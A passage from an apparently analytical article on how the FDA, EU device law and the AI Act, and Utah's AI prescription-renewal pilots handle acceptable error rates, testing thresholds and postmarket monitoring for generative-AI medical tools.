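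According to the law firm WSGR, the agency also asks whether the comparator should sometimes be the care a patient would otherwise get. That could be a clinician's unaided judgement, a specialist appointment after a delay, or nothing. A device that is wrong 8% of the time fails against the median doctor in the example above, but it may still help someone who can't see a doctor for two months. The same product could therefore be acceptable in a remote village but not in a teaching hospital. The FDA notes that testing the clinician and the software together may make more sense for some uses. If a nurse corrects half of the errors in an AI's draft replies, the error rate that patients face is halved, but a test of the software alone wouldn't show this.

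Comparisons with a reference clinician can also require a lot of grading. In the example, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 4% of a device's answers are unsafe would take about 800 graded answers if the true rate is 3%, and about 25,000 if it is 3.8%. The FDA asks how makers should choose sample sizes, and it is open to language models doing the grading if they are as independent as human graders would have to be.

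The Innolitics article's author has promoted this idea since 2024 and proposed having experts audit the AI grader, with a target acceptance rate above 95%. For rare errors, 95% accuracy would be too low. If 1% of a device's answers are unsafe, a grader that misjudges 5% of both safe and unsafe answers will flag about 5.9% of all answers, and most of those flags will be false alarms. Human experts can correct for this by grading a subset themselves, but the estimated error rate then depends on how well they agree with each other.

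According to Lenz, the FDA should arguably have addressed how to write design inputs for generative AI before discussing risk and testing. Design inputs are the requirements a maker writes down for its product at the start of development, and in device law, acceptance criteria derive from them. For a medication chatbot, one might be that when two drugs have a serious interaction, the chatbot mentions it in 99.5% of answers about them. The FDA acknowledges that generative AI gives varied outputs and may change continuously, but it doesn't discuss how to write requirements for such a product.

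The comparators partly address this objection, since a median clinician's error rate can serve as a requirement. But someone still has to choose the comparator and decide which mistakes count as unsafe and whether matching a doctor is enough. Currently, the maker would probably propose all of this, and FDA reviewers would accept or reject it one application at a time. If the agreed criteria stay confidential, outsiders will know as little about the next device's threshold as they do about UpDoc's.

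### Long conversations and needless emergency visits

A chatbot can start by giving general information and end up telling someone what to do. Suppose a woman asks what causes tightness in the chest, and the chatbot correctly lists muscle strain, anxiety and heart problems. She says she moved furniture yesterday, and it replies that strain is plausible. She mentions that her left arm aches and asks whether she can wait until morning. If the chatbot answers that rest will probably help, it has given dangerous advice, even though a grader might accept each of its earlier replies.

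The FDA wants to assess such systems on realistic trajectories, meaning the course that conversations are likely to take in practice. Its suggested tests include how long a device takes to recommend urgent care as symptoms develop, and whether it avoids reassuring people too much. Errors would then be counted roughly per episode. The choice of trajectories would also matter, because a device will probably have a lower error rate if simulated patients mention every symptom in their first message than if they remember an aching arm ten minutes later.

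Escalation means directing someone to more urgent care, and the agency also treats both unnecessary and missed escalation as device errors. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would fill waiting rooms, expose people to unnecessary tests, and perhaps lead them to ignore its advice.

A single error rate is a poor measure of harm. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms and 20 of them need emergency care. One chatbot sends all 1,000 to hospital. Another sends 19 of the 20, along with 100 people who don't need to go. The first makes 980 errors and the second makes 101, but one of those 101 is a missed emergency. The first chatbot is better only if one missed emergency is worse than 880 needless visits. That may well be true if the missed patient dies, and false if the patient is only treated a few hours late. The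 FDA counts both kinds of error as harm but doesn't suggest how to weigh them against each other. A maker could set separate limits for missed emergencies and needless referrals, which would at least make the trade-off visible.

Therapy chatbots also consist entirely of conversation. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency, discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then variants, including one available without a prescription. In its background text, the FDA described growing demand for "AI therapists" that hold individualized conversations with users, some of which offer diagnoses. The agency noted that these products can produce unlimited different outputs, and that they often rely on general models that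 may not be medical devices themselves and are meant to change quickly.

Several of the benchmarking elements in the 2026 paper suit these products. Testers would check whether a device withstands emotional manipulation by the user, whether it uses coercive language and whether it recognizes an emergency late in a long conversation. A median clinician would be harder to use as a comparator here, because therapists see a patient for perhaps an hour a week, while a chatbot may be available at three in the morning, when many people realistically have nobody else to talk to.

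### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. WSGR lists three ways to do this: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as users, data or the model change. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those systems.

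Innolitics strongly supports the trade. A premarket study covers one version of a model and one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring continues as long as people use the product. It can catch failures nobody predicted and reveal when a supplier has changed the underlying model without telling the device maker. Innolitics has an interest in this because it sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, and its author proposed the trade to the FDA's advisory committee in 2024. The argument about unpredicted failures is still good, since the home glucose meters recalled in April 2026 had already passed their premarket tests.

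The main argument against the trade is that patients bear the risk while the maker collects the evidence. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and has a million conversations a month. If clinicians review 500 of these each month, they have a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous ones in the first month, when about 1,000 people will get such advice. Reviewers who do find one may not be able to tell what the user did next. A larger premarket test could have found the problem before anyone was at risk. But if the device is better than the care people now get, delaying it for a long premarket study also leads to deaths, and those are harder to notice.

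Monitoring works best for errors that are common or easy to detect automatically, such as wrong unit conversions. The case for testing before release is much stronger for rare and severe errors. Monitoring needs a threshold as much as a premarket study does. Repeating the benchmarks every month achieves little unless somebody has decided at which score the maker must fix or withdraw the device.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will let postmarket data make up for open questions about a device. The agency's earlier guidance also suggested this for questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept it in practice. The rules may also need to change, because the current quality regulation requires new testing after release only when the design changes, and a device based on generative AI can get worse without anything its maker would recognize as a design change.

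### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them, with worked examples. It argues that without them, makers may describe similar devices differently and reviewers will have no common standard. It also fears that sharp boundaries, where a small difference in description leads to a much heavier burden, would push makers to design around the boundaries instead of the risk. It agrees with the FDA that needless referrals matter as well as missed emergencies.

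The Chamber opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication, and wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This is a reasonable refinement, and closer to P2 than a general rule about patients would be. But it would do little to help makers of chatbots for home use, because their users usually have no qualified person to review the output.

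The Chamber also wants to replace "competency" with tests of specific tasks, because it thinks the word implies a general, human-like ability. A device that scores 95% on a broad exam could still be bad at the task a patient needs, so separate results for each task would be more informative. The Chamber wants the FDA to develop the evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies rather than alone, which would give companies a say in how hard the tests of their own products are.

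Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight. The providers' position conflicts with the FDA's approach to decision support software, which relies on a clinician to catch mistakes. If clinicians refuse that role, or can't perform it for hundreds of drafts a day, the software itself must have a lower error rate.

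After the committee's 2024 meeting, AdvaMed, the main lobby group for device companies, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). In a separate pre-2026 consultation on monitoring AI devices, industry groups opposed universal postmarket requirements and patients asked for stronger reporting, MedTech Dive reported. If companies win lighter premarket testing and also keep monitoring requirements weak, the FDA will have accepted more uncertainty without gaining much evidence from monitoring.

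## European device law and the EU AI Act

In the European Union, two laws cover a language model that helps doctors choose a diagnosis or a treatment. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since 2021 and determines whether the product may go on sale. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, and these duties start in August 2028 for medical devices. Both laws require the maker to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and neither sets a maximum error rate. A certifier called a notified body checks the maker's reasoning, but outsiders can rarely read that reasoning or the certifier's assessment.

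### A certified language model

The German technology association VDE (2025) reported that in February 2025 Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation, knew of no approved device based on a large language model. Two months later a notified body had certified one, Prof. Valmed. VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release of 10 April, describes it as the first AI tool for clinical decision support to be certified in risk class IIb, the second highest of four. VDE is not a neutral source, since it advised the company and, with the state of Hesse, founded the testing centre that developed the software.

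When a doctor types a question, the software searches a library of more than 2.5 million medical documents, and the language model writes an answer with references from the passages found. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* explains that this technique, retrieval-augmented generation, can reduce invented facts and citations. Some kinds of error remain. For example, if a doctor asks for the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys, the search could find the right guideline but the model could copy the dose for healthy kidneys from the line above. A doctor who opens the reference will see the mistake, but one who doesn't may trust the answer more because it has a reference.

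iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, written by a British competitor, summarizes the product's instructions and terms of use. The instructions describe recommendations for diagnosing, treating or monitoring disease. Users must have medical training and may not rely on the tool alone. The terms add that the output may contain errors, is not medical advice and is not specific to a patient. T-Systems, a commercial partner, describes something closer to patient-specific advice: a general practitioner opens the tool inside the practice software and gets recommendations based on the patient's age, sex and medical history. The difference matters because a maker assesses its risks for a stated use, and an answer about one patient's treatment is easier to act on than a summary of a guideline.

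### Rule 11 and the risk class

Under classification rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I, and its makers generally certify it themselves.

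Read literally, the rule would put much decision-support software in class III, because a wrong decision about chest pain can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states' authorities, softens this in its official guidance by also considering how much the information contributes to the decision. For patients in a critical condition, software that diagnoses or treats belongs in class III, software that only guides the next step in care belongs in class IIb, and software that only informs the doctor belongs in class IIa. The grid is similar to the one the FDA proposed in August 2026, and neither includes the error rate.

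Makers can therefore put similar products in different classes. Tandem Health, which sells AI software to clinicians, describes class IIa as typical for decision support. Prof. Valmed is in class IIb and covers all clinical specialties, including those that treat strokes and heart attacks. VDE's announcement doesn't explain how the company arrived at that class.

The class determines how closely a notified body examines the product and how much the public learns about it. It also determines whether the product is high-risk under the AI Act, which depends on whether device law requires an outside assessment.

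### Reducing risk as far as possible

The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as reducing them as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. ISO 14971 also lets a company adopt a softer policy of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which allows it to consider cost.

Suppose a decision support tool gives a dangerously wrong dose in 8 of every 1,000 answers about medicines, and its maker's plan allows 10. Checking every dose against a drug database would reduce the figure to 3 but cost €2 million a year. Under the softer policy, the maker could argue that the tool already meets its limit and that the expense is out of proportion. Under the MDR, the maker should add the check, because meeting its own limit doesn't end its duty to reduce risk, and cost is not an accepted excuse. Suppose a strict filter could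 then reduce the figure from 3 to 1 by refusing a third of all questions about medicines. The maker may leave this filter out if patients would lose more from the missing answers than they would gain from the avoided mistakes.

This duty is hard to apply to language models, because a better one comes out every few months. If a new model would halve the rate of wrong doses, keeping the old one is arguably a failure to reduce risk as far as possible. The MDR holds manufacturers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which presumably gives them some time but doesn't specify how much. Changing the model also takes work, since the notified body has to approve changes that could affect safety or performance.

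After reducing the risks, the maker weighs the remaining risks against the benefits to patients. Suppose that doctors working alone miss the right diagnosis in 100 of 1,000 patients with unclear symptoms. With the tool they catch 30 of those, but its suggestions lead them away from the right diagnosis in 10 other patients. They now miss 80 instead of 100, so the tool seems worth having. That would be less clear if the 30 were mostly mild thyroid problems and the 10 included several cancers.

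The MDR requires makers to plan a clinical evaluation, a structured review of the evidence that the device works and is safe. The plan must list the parameters used to judge whether the balance of benefits and risks is acceptable, based on the state of the art in medicine. The maker writes this list, which is probably the closest thing in European device law to an acceptance threshold. The MDR doesn't tell makers how to weigh one kind of error against another.

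### What the notified body checks

A notified body is an organization, usually a private company, that a national authority designates to assess products. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees. For software in class IIb, the notified body audits the maker's quality management system and reviews the technical documentation of at least one representative device from each group of similar products.

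This documentation includes a table of the MDR's safety requirements. In the template in OpenRegulatory's *Checklist*, the maker records whether each requirement applies, which standard it followed and which document contains the proof. For the requirement to design for the knowledge and condition of the intended users, the template cites a usability standard, the statement of intended use and a table of risks. It marks the requirement about wear during the device's lifetime as not applicable, because software doesn't wear out. Team-NB (2023), an association of notified bodies, complained in its advice to makers of laboratory tests that some documentation was disorganized and information in it was hard to find.

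The notified body also examines the clinical evaluation. Guidance by the MDCG (2020) divides the evidence for software into three parts. For the antibiotic question, the maker would have to show that adjusting the dose to kidney function is medically sound, that the software reliably produces the adjusted dose from the doctor's question, and that doctors who use it in practice get a clinically useful result. An error rate measured on test questions covers only the second part.

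If the evidence is weak, the notified body can ask for more tests, restrict the certificate to certain groups of patients, require studies after release or refuse certification. It audits the company at least once a year, and the certificate lasts for up to five years. The notified body has no official maximum error rates for language models to apply, so it assesses whether the maker's criteria are reasonable and whether the evidence meets them. One notified body could therefore accept a tool that gives dangerous answers 1% of the time while another accepts a similar tool at 3%, and neither would necessarily be breaking a rule.

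Once a device is released, the MDR also requires its maker to report each serious incident, and any statistically significant increase in less serious ones over the frequency it expected. The maker of a language model must therefore document how often it expects less serious incidents and have a way to detect when they happen more often. Doctors often won't report a wrong answer they caught in time, so the real frequency may be much higher than the recorded one.

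### What is public about Prof. Valmed's errors

VDE's announcement describes "rigorous testing" and gives no results. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIb software such as this product.

Prof. Valmed's *Evidence and Publications* reports that the tool correctly answered 91.3% of a set of training questions on multiple sclerosis. GPT-4o and postgraduate students each scored 82.2%, and a version of GPT-4o with access to course materials scored 86.8%. The company also reports that Prof. Valmed gave no incorrect answers to open-ended questions.

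These figures come from *Can Large Language Models Match MS Specialist Training?* (Inojosa et al., 2025). They can't have been part of the evidence for the certificate, because the researchers tested Prof. Valmed between 28 and 30 April 2025, almost three weeks after VDE announced the certification. They had tested the other two models on 31 December 2024, so the study also compares software from different months.

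The study was designed for education, and its questions came from a master's programme on the disease. Its score doesn't separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. The study also covers only one disease, while the certificate covers a tool for every specialty. It is encouraging that no open-ended answers were incorrect, but how encouraging depends on the number of questions.

Other researchers have tested the product since. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* compares it with a general chatbot and another medical AI tool. A University of Marburg trial comes closer to measuring the effect on patients. The trial, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, tests whether physicians identify rheumatic diseases better with Prof. Valmed than with conventional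 decision support. Syfrah, a trial-tracking website, lists it as completed, with a start in October 2025 and a target of 82 participants. This design would capture cases in which a doctor corrects the tool and cases in which the tool misleads the doctor. The trial also started after the product was certified.

Neither VDE's announcement nor the company's evidence page gives a rate of unsafe answers, a maximum rate that the company set for itself, or the notified body's reasons for accepting that maximum. The company and its notified body may have much better evidence in their files, but a hospital in Munich can't learn from these two sources how often the tool recommends a dangerous dose. An American doctor who prescribes UpDoc is in much the same position.

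### Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law also requires a notified body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to cover the vast majority of AI devices. The exceptions are mainly class I products that manufacturers certify themselves.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system much like the one in ISO 14971. The provider, which for a device is normally its manufacturer, identifies the risks and reduces them as far as is "technically feasible" through design. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment or what criterion applies. Because the duty falls on the provider, the provider judges first. The notified body can disagree before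 the product goes on sale, and a national authority can do so afterwards.

The same article more specifically requires makers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This goes further than the MDR. The maker of a decision support tool, for example, would have to write down a limit before the test, such as at most 1% of answers about doses being dangerous. But the maker chooses that limit, and it goes into technical documentation that the public normally can't read.

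Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and keep it throughout their lifetime. The manufacturer must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use, so a doctor could at least look up a number. This goes beyond what the MDR requires. The MDR makes manufacturers state limits of accuracy for diagnostic and measuring devices, a rule that works well for thermometers but is much harder to apply to a paragraph of advice.

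The declared number will depend on the metric. Suppose graders check 1,000 answers and find 920 correct and complete, 60 that leave out something minor and 20 that are dangerous. The maker could declare that 92% of answers are correct, or that 98% are safe. It could also declare a score of 95% on a medical exam, which would have little to do with either figure. Article 15 requires "relevant" metrics, and a notified body could insist on the share of dangerous answers. If it doesn't, three competitors could each declare a different metric, and doctors could not compare their products. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually solve this.

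### Draft standards and the 2025 guidance

European product laws often leave the details to harmonized standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A maker that follows such a standard can presume it meets the legal requirement. In principle, a standard could contain the numbers that Articles 9 and 15 leave out.

The draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, does not set a maximum error rate. It broadly follows the process in ISO 14971, and its main addition is to cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A tool that is wrong in 2% of answers overall, but in 6% of those about patients who describe their symptoms in broken German, might pass a conventional safety assessment and still discriminate. The maker also has to decide whether that difference is acceptable, and a risk matrix based on injuries offers little help with this.

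The Commission also requested a standard on accuracy, which it defined as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. This definition is broader than the share of correct outputs. It suits language models because an answer can contain only true statements and still omit essential information, but it also gives makers more freedom to choose what to count.

The standards are late. According to the trade website MedDeviceGuide, the first relevant draft, on quality management, reached public consultation on 30 October 2025, although the target had been April. Lawmakers later cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

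In June 2025, the device authorities and the board of national AI authorities published MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding set of questions and answers on using both laws together. The guidance explains that the two laws apply at the same time and complement each other. A product's class under the MDR helps determine whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, but high-risk status doesn't raise its MDR class. Makers can keep a single quality management system and technical file, and build the AI Act's tests and risk assessments into their existing ones.

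The maker of a decision support tool would therefore probably judge acceptable risk once and use that judgement under both laws. This avoids duplicated work and prevents the company from calling the same error acceptable in one file and unacceptable in another. However, the AI Act may not add a fresh opinion, since the same company makes the judgement and the same notified body may review it. The guidance contains no error rates.

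### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Medical device companies wanted more than a delay to the Act's requirements. Industry associations including MedTech Europe lobbied for the AI requirements to apply to devices only through device law, and the European Parliament supported them, according to Taylor Wessing. This change would move devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. The Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to products in Section B. Lawmakers instead build similar requirements into the law for each sector.

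That proposal failed for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, moved only machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe noted of the provisional deal that medical technologies would remain subject to parallel requirements, but it did get the postponement it had recommended. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted to link the new dates to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

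As of December 2026, the timetable for medical devices is as follows:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit for products already under equivalent rules |
| 27 January 2028 | End of an 18-month period in which existing notified bodies may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI |
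| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Articles 9 and 15, start to apply to devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The August 2027 deadline for limiting duties under the AI Act may matter most for error rates. The Commission can limit any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for a type of product if device law offers at least equivalent protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Manufacturers will probably argue that the MDR already covers risk management, and they have a good case for most of Article 9. Their case is weaker for thresholds fixed before testing and for declared accuracy, because the MDR has no clear equivalent for software that gives written advice. If the Commission also removed those two duties, European doctors would lose the most useful information that the AI Act would otherwise give them.

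The new rules also exempt a system from the high-risk requirements if its maker lawfully sells at least one unit before 2 August 2028. The maker can then keep selling the same type and model as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Prof. Valmed has had its certificate since 2025, so in its current form it may never have to declare its accuracy under Article 15. The exemption doesn't cover systems intended for public authorities, and the amended article does not clarify whether a public hospital is one.

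This exemption could discourage makers from improving their products. Suppose a company sells a tool in 2027 that gives dangerous answers 2% of the time, and in 2029 it could reduce the rate to 0.5% by switching to a new language model. The switch would probably count as a significant change, so the new version would have to meet all the AI Act's requirements, from which the old version is exempt. The MDR requires makers to reduce risk as far as possible, which favors switching, but a notified body would have to enforce that duty.

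Notified bodies also need new expertise. They must be designated under the AI Act to assess devices under it, and the European Union introduced codes to specify which technologies each body is competent to assess. Generative AI has its own code, separate from those for systems that process images or structured data, so a body that has certified X-ray software for years doesn't automatically qualify to assess a language model.

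The arrangement may change again, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Taylor Wessing expects that revision to settle the conflict between the two laws. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus's changes are more cosmetic than real, and that the EU has bought time without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. For the duties on error rates, this is largely accurate so far, since Articles 9 and 15 still apply to devices and still contain no numbers.

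### A chatbot with no medical purpose

None of this applies to a general chatbot, even when someone asks it about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. As in the US, the manufacturer's intended purpose determines whether software is a medical device. Under the MDR's preamble, general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in healthcare, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

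A disclaimer doesn't exempt an "AI doctor" in an app store from the MDR, because its company claims a medical purpose for it. If the app has no certificate, the rules apply but haven't been enforced. A company that offers a general-purpose assistant makes no such claim, so it needs no clinical evaluation, notified body or plan with criteria for acceptable medical risk, even though its assistant may answer far more medical questions than the app does.

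The AI Act doesn't fill this gap. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it about their health, so Articles 9 and 15 don't apply. A system intended for triaging emergency patients would be high-risk even if it weren't a device. A chatbot's provider must tell users that they are talking to an AI. Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks, which can include large-scale damage to public health. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice each set their own criteria for which systemic risks are acceptable. The code concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. One wrong answer about warfarin is not a systemic risk, and it is unclear how many such answers would amount to one.

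Two other laws could still influence the error rate. If a chatbot qualifies as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its provider has to assess and reduce risks to public health and have outside auditors check its compliance. The EU's new product liability rules cover software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a chatbot's answer could argue in court that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court would then have to decide what level of safety people are entitled to expect from a general assistant, though only for one injury and long after the product's release.

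European law therefore demands the most documentation from products whose users are best able to catch mistakes. A doctor using Prof. Valmed has medical training and can open the reference, while the man with the sore back lacks that training and often has no reference to check.

### Whether the law should contain numbers

European lawmakers have good reasons not to set one legal error rate for every device. A tool that lists ten possible diagnoses for a rare disease is useful even if nine are wrong, because the doctor is looking for ideas. A tool that calculates chemotherapy doses will kill people if it is wrong one time in ten. A 1% limit would ban the diagnostic tool and be far too lenient for the dose calculator. A fixed limit would also become outdated. One that was ambitious for the language models of 2023 would be easy for those of 2026 to meet, and amending a European law takes years.

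An open duty to reduce risk as far as possible can also be stricter than a numeric limit. At least in theory, a maker under that duty has to keep working on the problem after its error rate reaches 1.9%, when a 2% limit would let it stop. Fixed limits on a particular test also encourage companies to train their models for that test, and the models may then do worse on the questions doctors ask in practice.

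The argument against this approach is that manufacturers decide for themselves what error rate is acceptable. A company that has spent millions on a product has an interest in finding its error rate acceptable, and the notified body that reviews this judgement depends on such companies for its income. Some checks exist, since notified bodies do refuse applications, and national authorities supervise them and can withdraw their designation. But without a common limit, the reviewer has to argue that a particular company's 3% is too high, and the company can reply that no rule requires a lower rate. Companies that hold themselves to 0.5% may take longer to reach the market and get no public credit for it.

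Most arguments for leaving thresholds open are objections to a single number for all products. They are much weaker against numbers for a narrow group of products that do the same job, and the EU already sets some of these. Its specifications for HIV screening tests require that at least 99.5% of uninfected blood donors test negative, in a study of at least 5,000 donors. Both the MDR and the AI Act allow the Commission to adopt common specifications when standards are missing or insufficient. The Commission could start with tasks that have a clear right answer, such as adjusting a dose to kidney function or naming a serious drug interaction, and leave open-ended diagnosis to the judgement of manufacturers and notified bodies.

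The arguments for flexibility also don't justify keeping the chosen thresholds secret. From August 2028, the maker of a new device will have to set a threshold before testing and declare the accuracy it achieved, but only the achieved accuracy will appear in the instructions for use. Publishing both would let a hospital see that one company aimed for at most 1% dangerous answers and another for at most 3%, and ask the second company why it chose the higher limit. Competitors would learn very little about how a product works from a single percentage and the definition of a dangerous answer.

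## Utah's agreement thresholds for AI prescription renewals

Utah is letting companies test AI systems that renew prescriptions, and it has published minimum agreement rates for one of them, Legion Health's system for renewing psychiatric medicines. The agreement rate is the share of AI decisions that a reviewing clinician would also have made. Doctors review the system's first 250 requests before the pharmacy gets the prescription, and the agreement rate must be above 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate must be above 99% before the company moves to spot checks. Utah has similar agreements with Doctronic, whose signed contract contains no such threshold, and with Nolla Health, whose AI writes new prescriptions for acne.

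### How the state suspends its own rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can sign regulatory mitigation agreements, in which the state promises not to enforce certain rules against a company for a limited time while the company tests a product and reports the results. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two earlier agreements, one for a teenage mental health app that schools can offer and one for a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions.

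Doctronic signed its twelve-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025 and launched in January 2026. The signed version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not act against the company for unlawful conduct when its AI authorizes a renewal, or discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. Both promises depend on Doctronic keeping to the agreement's terms. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and patients keep their right to sue.

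Utah can't waive federal law. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. In practice, that leaves Utah to decide how much error is acceptable.

### Doctronic's review phases

Suppose a woman in Utah is about to run out of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. She proves her identity online and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the label against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The AI then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or recent lab tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it renews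 the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it escalates the case to a doctor, who decides. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy receives it. In the third phase, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The FDA is considering a similar trade on a larger scale, with less certainty before release and more monitoring after it.

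The contract lists several benchmarks for these phases, including the share of requests the AI approves, the agreement rate and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy, but it sets no required value for any of them. Doctronic could finish the first phase with 99% agreement or 85%, and nothing in the contract would determine whether it may move to the next phase. The phases come from Doctronic's own proposal, which the state attached to the contract.

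Accounts also differ on what the 250 refers to. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm article, describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also gives 250 per group of medicines, but follows it with a review of the next 1,000. In the signed text, the 250 is the total number of patients. The Office can amend the plan in writing, so the parties may have changed the number since. The approved drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 per class would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act without a doctor's prior review. If the total is 250, doctors might see very few patients on blood thinners before that point.

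### Legion Health and Nolla Health

The Utah Department of Commerce, the Office's parent department, publishes the thresholds for Legion. Legion's system renews maintenance drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, and is not allowed to handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must refer the patient to a clinician if the patient asks for one or if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. The department gives no reason for choosing the 98% and 99% thresholds.

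Nolla's AI is the first in Utah to prescribe a drug to someone who isn't already taking it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review, which becomes less strict after 100 patients and again after 500.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | Starting acne treatment |
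| Doctor reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, above 98% agreement | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, above 99% agreement | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

Nolla's system has the hardest task of the three but gets the shortest review. It has to diagnose skin conditions, while the other two continue a treatment that a clinician has already chosen. But it can only choose from a short list of topical treatments, and a poorly chosen acne cream will usually do less damage than a wrongly renewed heart drug. The state can reasonably accept more errors when each one is less serious, though a short review is also less likely to catch rare reactions.

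The state has also tightened some of its terms. Its contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets outside auditors vetted by the Office receive patient data without names to validate the company's statistics. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that such evaluators arrived in October. Nolla was one of three new pilots that month, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

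### What passing Legion's thresholds proves

Legion can have at most 4 disagreements in 250 requests to stay above 98% agreement, and at most 9 in the next 1,000 to stay above 99%.

A mediocre system can pass such a test by luck. Suppose that in the long run doctors would disagree with an AI on 3% of requests. In a batch of 250 they would disagree seven or eight times on average, but about 13% of the time they would disagree four times or fewer. The table shows the chance of passing each stage for several true rates, assuming that disagreements are independent.

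| True disagreement rate | Passes first stage (at most 4 in 250) | Passes second stage (at most 9 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.001% |

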